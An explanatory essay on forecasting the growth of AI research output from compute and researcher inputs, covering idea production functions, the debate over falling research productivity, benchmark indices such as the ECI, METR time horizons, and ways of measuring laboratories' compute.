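# Forecasting the Growth of AI Research Output from Compute and Researchers

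## Production functions, idea models and the slowdown in research productivity

AI research is the search for better ways to build, train and run artificial intelligence systems. Its two main inputs are skilled researchers and the computing power (compute) they use to test their ideas. Its outputs are papers, more efficient algorithms and more capable models. Staff and chips are fairly easy to count, and companies often announce well ahead how many they intend to add, so forecasters would like to use the growth rates of compute and staff to predict how fast research output will grow.

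Economists have long studied how the output of factories and farms depends on their inputs, and since about 1990 they have studied research the same way. AI forecasters have mostly adopted their equations. Much of the disagreement about whether AI progress will speed up, stall or follow the supply of chips is about the size of two or three exponents in those equations.

### Elasticities and growth accounting

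An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory gets 1 percent more compute, keeps the same number of researchers, and produces 0.4 percent more research, the elasticity of its output with respect to compute is 0.4.

The simplest function in which elasticities stay the same however large the inputs grow is the Cobb-Douglas function, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who fitted it to American manufacturing in 1928. For AI research one can write it as

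Y = Z · E^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is research output, E is experimental compute (the computing power used to test ideas rather than train a final product) and L is the number of researchers. The exponent α is the compute weight, or the elasticity of output with respect to compute. Z is the residual, which is whatever changes output while the measured inputs stay the same. Because the two exponents add to 1, doubling both inputs doubles output. If α is 0.4, a laboratory that quadruples its compute and keeps the same staff gets 4^0.4, or about 1.74, times the output. If it instead doubles its staff and keeps the same compute, it gets 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times the output.

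The function implicitly assumes that enough extra compute can always make up for missing researchers. Other functions let the ease of replacing researchers with compute vary, and economists disagree about which kind suits AI.

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow used a function of this family to take growth apart, a procedure now called growth accounting. One measures how fast the output grew and how fast each input grew, multiplies each input's growth by its elasticity, and subtracts. Suppose that in one year a laboratory's experimental compute grows by 10 percent, its research staff by 5 percent and its output by 9 percent, and that α is 0.4. Compute then accounts for 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points of the growth and researchers for 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. The other 2 points are growth in the residual. (Percentages add up like this only when they are small. For inputs that multiply several times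 over in a year, as compute in AI has done, one does the same sum with logarithms.)

Solow took the elasticities from the national accounts. He argued that in a competitive economy each input earns what it adds at the margin, so capital's share of income equals capital's elasticity. He found that machines and buildings explained only about an eighth of the growth in American output per hour worked between 1909 and 1949. The other seven eighths was the residual, which economists also call total factor productivity, or TFP. They usually interpret it as technology, although it also includes every measurement error.

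Growth accounting divides past growth between measured inputs and an unexplained residual. If the residual accounts for most of that growth, a forecast that only projects the inputs forward will miss most of future growth, so a forecaster also needs to explain where the residual comes from.

### The idea production function

Paul Romer supplied such an account in 1990, in work that later won him a Nobel Prize. In his model, firms pay researchers to find ideas, and ideas differ from machines in that everyone can use them at once: a company that builds a second factory needs new machines for it, but can reuse the blueprints. Charles Jones generalised Romer's equation in 1995, and most later work, including the work on AI, uses a version of this idea production function:

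dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^φ

The left side of the equation is the rate at which technology improves, and A is the current level of technology. In models of a whole economy, A stands for the stock of ideas. In models of AI, it is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. R is research effort, a single quantity into which all research inputs are combined, which could be done with the Cobb-Douglas function above. θ is a constant that sets the scale, and the debate is about the other two parameters, λ and φ.

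λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the flow of new ideas. But people who work in parallel get in each other's way: two teams run the same experiment, or race towards the same result, and only one of them adds anything. In that case λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the flow only 1.41 times, and doubling the flow takes four times the effort. A value above 1 is conceivable, if larger groups specialise and help one another along.

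φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. Old ideas can be tools for finding new ones, which pushes φ up. They can also be the easy ones, already taken, which pushes it down (economists speak of "fishing out" a pond). Suppose that research effort never changes, and that technology stands at 100 and is improving by 3 points a year. What happens by the time it has reached 200, and then 400, depends on φ:

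| φ | Yearly gain at 200 | Growth rate at 200 | Yearly gain at 400 | Growth rate at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3% | 12 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 2.1% | 6 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5% | 3 | 0.75% |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.75% | 0.75 | 0.19% |

"Ideas are getting harder to find" can therefore mean either that the yearly gain is shrinking or that the percentage growth rate is falling. The yearly gain shrinks only if φ is below 0, but the growth rate falls whenever φ is below 1, even if each researcher adds more every year than the year before. People who argue about the slowdown in research often have different rows of this table in mind.

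Romer set both exponents to 1. Dividing his equation by A gives a growth rate of θ·R, so a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, which would take an economy from 3 percent growth to 6 percent. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) notes that Romer considered the possibility that a larger stock of ideas might make discovery harder, but thought recent history offered no evidence for it.

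The United States had been adding researchers for decades. Under Romer's equation, its growth rate should have risen with them, but it had stayed at around 2 percent a year. Jones therefore let φ fall below 1. In his model, a fixed research effort still improves technology every year, but by a shrinking percentage, and research effort must keep rising to hold that percentage steady. A country that moves more of its people into research reaches a higher level of technology and grows faster for a while, but its long-run growth rate depends on growth in the population, and so in the supply of researchers.

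Romer later accepted Jones's main point. In a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that his 1990 model made growth accelerate much too fast as the number of researchers rose, and that Jones was right to want some kind of diminishing returns. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) quotes the interview.

### The long-run return to research

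With φ below 1, the idea production function gives a simple rule for the long run. Divide both sides by A, so that the left side becomes the growth rate of technology, g_A:

g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(φ−1)

Now suppose that this growth rate is constant. Then the right side must be constant as well, so the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(φ−1). In terms of growth rates, with g_R for the growth rate of research effort,

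λ · g_R − (1−φ) · g_A = 0

and therefore

g_A = r · g_R, where r = λ / (1−φ)

The return to research, r, is the number of times technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, r is 2, so research effort that grows by 5 percent a year sustains technology growth of 10 percent a year.

The rule g_A = r·g_R holds only when growth is constant, as its derivation assumed, a state economists call a balanced growth path. Otherwise, the growth rate of technology changes at a proportional rate of λ·g_R − (1−φ)·g_A, and this adjustment can be slow. If, in the example just given, the growth of effort jumps from 5 to 20 percent a year, the rule gives 40 percent growth in technology. But technology is still growing at 10 percent on the day of the jump, and takes about five and a half years to reach even 20 percent. If effort instead stops growing altogether,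 the rule gives zero, yet technology is still improving by 5 percent a year twenty years later. In AI, the growth of inputs is rarely constant for long, and the rule will be wrong for years when applied to a field whose budgets have just surged or are about to level off.

Steady growth in effort and technology is also not enough to estimate λ and φ separately. It determines only r, the ratio of the two growth rates, and λ = 1 with φ = 0.5 gives the same r of 2 as λ = 0.5 with φ = 0.75. Technology responds to a change in effort at different speeds under the two pairs, so distinguishing them requires data from a period when effort departs from its trend.

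### The fall in research productivity

For a long time defenders of Romer's model had a way out. Perhaps research on each single product stays as productive as ever, and the economy merely keeps adding products, so that researchers spread out over more and more of them. National totals would then look like a decline that no actual laboratory was experiencing. To close off this escape, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, went looking for the decline inside particular industries, products and firms. (The Jones is the same one.)

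"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort devoted to it. In Romer's model, where φ = 1, this ratio is the constant θ. If the ratio falls, either φ is below 1 or something else has made research less productive.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by the "effective number of researchers", which is spending on research and development divided by the wage of a scientist. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. An industry spends 20 million dollars on research in 1950, when a scientist earns 20,000 dollars a year, and 80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns 80,000. Its effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years. If half the money went on laboratories and materials, the industry employed only 500 scientists, but that other spending counts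 as effort too. Bloom and colleagues say the method also allows for talent, since weaker scientists earn less and so add less to the total.

Dividing research spending by wages is a sensible way to measure research input in an industry where equipment prices and salaries rise together. In AI, however, chips have improved, so a laboratory that spends the same amount on compute two years in a row gets more computation in the second year, and dividing by wages leaves out that increase.

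Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace, 35 percent a year, held steady from 1971 to 2014. They found that the effective number of researchers needed to sustain it rose more than 18-fold over the same years, so research productivity in the industry fell by around 7 percent a year. The pattern was similar for crops. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, yields of the main American crops rose by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research aimed at raising them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

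Research effort across the whole American economy has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, while growth in TFP, the measure of technology used here, has slowed somewhat. According to figures that Guzey and colleagues take from the paper, aggregate research productivity was 41 times lower in the 2000s than in the 1930s, and the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate.

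These multiples are a poor guide to the returns to research because they don't account for how far the technology advanced. An 18-fold fall is small when transistor counts rose about a million-fold. The following estimates assume, for simplicity, that λ is 1 and that growth was roughly balanced in both cases. In chips, effort grew by about 6.7 percent a year and density by 35 percent, which makes r about 5 and φ about 0.8. In the economy as a whole, effort grew by nearly 4 percent a year and productivity by a little over 1 percent, which makes r about a third and φ about −2. Research productivity fell in both cases, but a doubling of effort produced about five doublings of chip density and only about a third of a doubling of national productivity. Falling research productivity alone doesn't show where AI algorithms lie in this range, and forecasters have tried to estimate their position directly.

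### Percentages or absolute gains

Whether research productivity is falling can depend on whether progress is measured as a percentage or an absolute amount. In Clancy's example, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant from 1980 to 2008, and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year. As yields rose from about 100 bushels towards 150, annual growth fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues would call this a decline in research productivity, but a plant breeder might reply that the same number of people are still producing the same improvement each year.

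Guzey and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the chip industry was adding transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. It had 18 times as many researchers, so each was adding about 64,000 times as many transistors. The same data give an 18-fold fall in research productivity if an idea adds a percentage to the number of transistors, or a 64,000-fold rise if it adds a fixed number. The transistor counts can't show which assumption is right.

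The critics also point out an inconsistency. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved, an absolute gain, because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. Crop yields and American TFP have also risen roughly in a straight line since the mid-twentieth century, but Bloom and colleagues measured those gains in percentages. The critics object to the medical case because if one picks the unit in which progress has been steady, output per year is steady by construction, and the result depends only on the number of researchers.

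Bloom and colleagues replied in a note that the critics printed with their essay. They wrote that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose percentages because living standards have grown exponentially for more than a century. They had already acknowledged in the paper that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. If a field makes only linear progress while its research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth is even harder to achieve there, which strengthens their case.

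The reply is right on the narrow question, but for a forecaster the disagreement mostly disappears. A φ of 0.8 in chips means that each researcher adds far more transistors than a predecessor did but increases the total by a smaller percentage. Corn, with constant effort and constant gains, has a φ of 0 in the table. Both sides can accept these numbers. Clancy's review finds that, across most of the measures people have tried, constant proportional progress has needed a growing research effort, and that the open disagreement is over what to call this. The criticism does show that the headline multiples from different fields aren't comparable with each other. A forecast that takes φ from a measure in one unit and applies it to a measure in another deserves caution.

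### Whether the inputs and outputs are the right ones

A second way to criticize the result is to accept the percentages but dispute the counts of research effort. Much of what chip companies spend on research isn't aimed at shrinking transistors. When Bloom and colleagues narrowed the count themselves, the 18-fold rise in effort fell to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues divide that figure by two for semiconductor research on other products, such as solar cells and sensors, by four for talent lost to software companies, and by two again for the bureaucracy of ageing firms. With these adjustments, effort halves instead of rising, which implies that transistor ideas have become twice as easy to find.

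The last three steps are assumptions the critics invented for the exercise, and they say they find a constant number of researchers implausible. The exercise therefore doesn't overturn the result, but it does show how much the estimate depends on which research is included. A single decision about this lowers the figure from 18-fold to 8-fold and raises r in chips from about 5 to about 7.

TFP is a weaker measure than transistor counts, and the critics have a stronger case against it. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Nobody thinks that American technology went backwards in those years. TFP also changes with recessions, regulation, and how well capital and labour are allocated among firms. Bloom and colleagues use aggregate TFP to help answer another objection, that every single technology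 eventually stops improving and progress comes from starting new ones, as when cars replaced horses. They accept that this could happen, but argue that new fields have not made up the difference, citing evidence from the whole economy and from firms that are free to invest in whatever is profitable. If TFP is unreliable, so is much of that evidence.

Fort and colleagues try to separate two things that TFP combines, how well research produces ideas and how well ideas produce growth. They linked patents to census records on all American private employers from 1977 to 2021 and used patents to measure ideas. Patents per dollar of research fell among publicly traded companies, as older studies had found, but rose among all firms. The elasticity of a firm's patents with respect to its research spending nearly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.48, so a firm that doubled its research spending got about 20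 percent more patents at the start of the period and about 40 percent more near the end. The pattern was the same for "breakthrough" patents, which later inventions built on and which were identified by comparing their text with that of earlier and later patents. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also continued to raise their sales per worker faster, with no sign that the link was weakening. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain declined.

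An Asterisk essay based on an earlier version of this work concluded that ideas have become harder to sell, not harder to find, and attributes this to markets. It cites research in which the typical firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones, which lowers the average for the economy.

That may well be part of what happened to American growth, but it is weaker evidence about φ than it looks. Patents per dollar of research measure the flow of ideas per unit of effort, which under Romer's equation should rise in proportion to the stock of ideas. The Asterisk essay puts the increase for the average firm at about 50 percent since 1977, but adds that the data are too noisy to be sure there was any increase. The total number of American patents ever granted more than doubled in that time. Taken at face value, these figures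 imply that φ is between 0 and 1, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the aggregate numbers but is consistent with Jones's model. Fort and colleagues also note that patents are only a subset of ideas, and that unpatented ideas could be the ones getting scarcer.

I think their more theoretical argument is better. They argue that Bloom and colleagues can fit any industry in any period by giving it its own φ, even though the equation has only one, and that economists have hardly ever tied a decline in growth directly to growth in the stock of ideas. A falling ratio could result from ideas getting harder to find, but also from worse institutions or slower adoption. Slower adoption explains little in the case of chip density, because a chip's density doesn't depend on whether anyone buys it. The same goes for an algorithm that reaches a given score with less compute.

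### Returns to the firm and returns to everyone

The most direct challenge comes from Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, who skip patents and look at revenue. If research productivity at private firms had really been falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, managers ought to have noticed and cut back. They have spent more. (This is suggestive at best. A 1 percent improvement is worth more to a bigger company, so it can pay to spend more on each percent.)

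Their main evidence comes from census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, which they use to estimate how a firm's revenue varies with its accumulated stock of research, holding labour, capital and materials fixed. This elasticity rose substantially. They then multiply it by the ratio of revenue to research stock to get the marginal return, which is the extra revenue from one more dollar of research stock. The size of the stock depends on how fast they assume old research loses its value, so they try rates from 10 to 30 percent a year. At every rate, the marginal return had doubled since the 1970s.

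Firms should keep investing in research until any extra return is gone, so a return that doubles and stays high needs explaining. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research had both fallen, which should have pushed returns down. Ando and colleagues infer that research now goes out of date much faster, so firms demand a higher return to make up for its shorter life. They attribute this to rivalry, because companies have become better both at finding ideas and at making each other's ideas worthless. For example, Nokia dropped its cheap smartphones once Apple and Google had better products.

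If they are right, both sides can be reading their data correctly. Revenue that one firm takes from another raises the return on the winner's research but adds little to what the economy can produce, so returns to the firm can double while national productivity grows no faster. The finding is evidence against the idea that researchers have run out of things to discover. It is much weaker evidence about r, which relates the total effort in a field to how far the field's technology advances, regardless of who profits. A frontier AI company may earn a high return on a model that a competitor makes obsolete four months later, so forecasters still have to measure AI's improvement directly rather than infer it from company returns.

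## Measures of AI research output

Between about 1970 and the early 2020s, the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years. Scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, doubled every two and a half to three years over the shorter period for which they exist, a pace that would multiply them by 10 to 16 over a decade. Both doubling rates come from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025). A newer measure, the length of task that a model can complete, has doubled every four to seven months.

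Using the same data on research effort, forecasters get a return to research, r, three to four times as high when they measure output by benchmarks as when they count papers.

### Papers and patents

Douglas and Verstyuk took their paper counts from the "artificial intelligence" category of Web of Science, a database of journals, conference proceedings and books. For patents, they searched the Espacenet database for "artificial intelligence". The ten-year doubling time is an average over the whole period. Since 2012 the number of patents has grown about as fast as benchmark scores, either because there were more AI inventions to patent or because applicants began to describe more of their inventions as AI.

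In the idea production function, papers per year correspond to the flow of new ideas, dA/dt, while the best benchmark score corresponds to the level of technology, A. The flow and the level grow at the same rate on a balanced growth path, but a surge in research effort raises the flow immediately and the level gradually.

A count gives every paper the same weight, so it tracks research only if the average paper keeps its value. Language models have made that assumption much weaker. The employment data that Douglas and Verstyuk compare with their output measures end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers can now draft a paper in a fraction of the time and can more easily split one finding into two papers. If this doubled the number of papers per finding over five years, the count would grow by 15 percent a year even if findings did not increase, twice the historical rate of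 about 7 percent.

Secrecy, by contrast, lowers the count. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company following that rule withholds the results that would most help its competitors. Fort and colleagues' warning that patents cover only some ideas applies at least as strongly to papers from frontier AI companies.

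### Single benchmarks

Benchmarks test the models themselves, so they cover companies that release products but publish nothing about their methods. But a benchmark measures progress only while models score well above the level of guessing, which is 25 percent on a four-option exam, and well below the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from chemistry to law, all frontier models since 2024 have scored between 88 and 93 percent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and differences within that range could be noise. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and they have replaced MMLU with harder ones such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4 percent in early 2025 to 44.7 percent with Google's Gemini 3.1.

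The growth rate of a benchmark score depends on whether the score is expressed as accuracy or as error rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy more than tripled while the error rate fell by only about a third. Near the top of a benchmark, the error rate shows the larger relative change. A model that goes from 90 to 95 percent raises its accuracy by 6 percent and halves its errors.

### The Aggregate State of the Art index

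To get a series that doesn't stop when a benchmark saturates, Douglas and Verstyuk combined thousands of them into one index, much as a stock-market index combines share prices. They used Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results. Its basic unit is a task paired with a dataset, such as image classification on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The site listed 8,858 valid pairs, though only 1,106 of them had ten or more results. The index takes four steps:

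1. For each pair, find the best result so far. When a new result beats it, record the proportional improvement. A rise in accuracy from 80 to 84 percent counts as 5 percent. If the benchmark reports errors, a fall from 20 to 16 percent counts as 20 percent.
2. Average all the improvements made on the same day, giving more weight to pairs with more results.
3. Multiply that average by the number of pairs that improved that day, divided by the number of pairs that joined the database in the past year.
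4. Add 1, and multiply the index by the result. Repeat for every day, then take the logarithm and set the series to 1 in 2009, when the database reached 50 pairs.

Suppose both improvements in the first step happen on the same day, the accuracy benchmark has 30 results and the error benchmark 10, and 100 pairs joined in the past year. The weighted average is (30 × 5 + 10 × 20) / 40 = 8.75 percent. The multiplier is 2 improvements / 100 new pairs = 0.02, so the index rises by 0.175 percent before the logarithm is applied.

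The two improvements in this example could be the same advance, because 80 percent accuracy is a 20 percent error rate. But the index gives it four times the weight if the benchmark's designers happened to report error rates instead of accuracy. The index also depends on which pairs are listed. Each game in a set of old Atari video games is a separate pair, so one new game-playing system can break dozens of records in a day. The third step makes growth depend on how often people add benchmarks. If they add twice as many in a year and models break the same number of records, each day's gain halves. The index can grow without limit, but its growth depends partly on what people choose to test.

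The last step in computing the index takes a logarithm. Douglas and Verstyuk treat the result as the logarithm of output, so the unlogged product doubles every two and a half to three years. If it doubles every three years, the logged index rises by about 0.23 a year. If the logged index were itself the measure of output, output would grow by 23 percent in the first year after 2009 and by only 7 percent a year a decade later. The same data can therefore be read as steady exponential growth or as steady absolute gains, as with corn yields.

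### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine benchmarks differently. They estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time, on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

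C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope, unrelated to the compute weight α. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73 percent if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88 percent if it is two units above.

Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them, so the scale can run from models that fail every hard test to models that pass every easy one.

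Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI instead sets the capability of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150.

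On the original scale, those two models were 0.84 units apart, so an ECI point is about 0.042 units. For a model that scores around 50 percent on a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, one more ECI point adds about one percentage point. Ho and colleagues also fitted their scale to task length. Under that fit, a model one ECI point higher can complete tasks about 17 percent longer. Epoch AI's rule of thumb from the launch of the index is similar, with 5 points roughly doubling task length.

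Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this linearity comes from the choice of formula. Let c = e^C and d = e^D, and the equation becomes

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. A capability C that rises by the same amount every year is now a capability c that grows by the same percentage every year. No benchmark result could favour one version over the other. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the general point: benchmark data may support the claim that one model is better than another without showing how much better, and questions about the speed of progress need to know how much.

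The effect on a growth rate is large. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 has an ECI of 126.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026 has 162.5. Converting that gain to other scales that rank the two models in the same order gives:

| Scale | Growth from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| ECI | 29% |
| Ho and colleagues' original scale | about 90% |
| Exponential of the original scale | about 4.6-fold |
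| Task length, at 5 ECI points per doubling | about 150-fold |

A percentage growth rate of the ECI is therefore meaningless and doesn't belong in the idea production function. This is a good reason for forecasters to prefer algorithmic efficiency, since changing the number assigned to a capability level doesn't change the training compute needed to reach it.

The ECI is better suited to showing changes of pace. The best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year among other models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures sped up: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the logarithm of task length. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, followed a straight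 line, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The index can also give false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months, but it also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. Old scores also change because Epoch AI refits the whole model as new results arrive. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier dataset and 153.1 in a later one.

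### The length of tasks that models can complete

An hour of human work is easier to grasp than an ECI point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it uses an estimate. Models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits the chance of success as

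p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI equation with the logarithm of t in place of an estimated difficulty. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a two-hour task, 67 percent for a one-hour task and 33 percent for a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is half an hour.

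A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours, because the human testers came to the tasks without background and the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Success on individual tasks is also more often all or nothing than the curve suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

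By early 2026, the best models' time horizons were approaching the length of the longest tasks in METR's set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were this long, so small choices in the analysis had large effects on the estimate. When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. When METR instead changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

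A growth rate can be accurate even when the individual measurements are not. If every human task time is twice what it should be, every time horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers.

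The choice of tasks can distort measured growth because it affects some models more than others. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to those of the two older models therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released about real work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap must come from different tasks and from extending METR's trend beyond its data, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June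 and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This matters more for a forecast than the gap does, though four months is a short time to judge a trend.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Choosing what to test is a large part of a researcher's job. A forecast that applies the growth of time horizons to research as a whole assumes that models' judgement about what to test improves as fast as their performance on work a computer can check.

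## Measures of compute and researchers used in AI research

In 2025 OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on cloud computing as in 2024. Its data centres ended the year with 3.2 times as much electrical capacity as they had at the start. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they could perform about 4.5 times as many operations per second. All three figures measure growth in OpenAI's compute. If compute were the only input to research, using the spending figure instead of the operations figure would make the estimated return to research, r, about 1.7 times as high.

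### Dollars, watts and operations

Spending on compute grows more slowly than the number of operations it buys, mainly because computing gets cheaper. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that AI chips have historically delivered about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, a laboratory with a flat budget gets 1.3 times as much compute after one year and 3.7 times as much after five. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) implies nearly the same rate. Across 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, performance doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware cost doubled every year, so performance per dollar rose about 26 percent a year.

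With a 30 percent improvement, OpenAI's 2.4-fold growth in spending becomes 3.1-fold growth in operations, still well short of 4.5-fold. Some of the remaining gap may come from timing. Spending covers the whole year, while capacity is measured on the last day, so chips that arrive in December count fully toward capacity but add almost nothing to that year's spending.

The operations figure is an estimate, because OpenAI has disclosed only its electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI converts this capacity into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, based on the 8-bit operations per second in each chip's specification. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI filled the capacity it added each year with the mix of chips Nvidia was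 selling at the time, allowing for a few months between sale and use. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but performs 2.5 times as many operations per second. A megawatt therefore powers about 690 H100-equivalents with the older chip and about 1,210 with the newer one, which is why OpenAI's operations grew faster than its power.

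The power method estimates OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI checked the result by dividing OpenAI's spending by the rental price of chips, and got 1.64 million. The two methods differ much more for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

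Prices don't always fall. By May 2026, demand from the leading laboratories had helped push up the price of renting a chip for an hour by about 30 percent that year. A company that doubled its spending on new rentals at those prices got only 1.54 times as much computing. (Long contracts at older prices would soften the effect.)

Even operations per second are an imperfect measure, because chips with the same specification can differ in how much useful work they do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who counts H100-equivalents would therefore underestimate the growth of compute for agents that do research.

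### World capacity and the laboratories' share

The best-known growth rate for compute is a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, since 2022. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI fitted this trend to the AI computing power that chip designers sold each quarter. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of six to eight months for the doubling time.

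That trend includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips and quarterly additions to capacity grew about sixfold. In a newer estimate, published in October 2026, Epoch AI found that additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The total stock of chips can grow faster than additions for a while after such a surge, and it roughly tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate. The nine-month doubling time is the better figure for a forecast that starts in late 2026.

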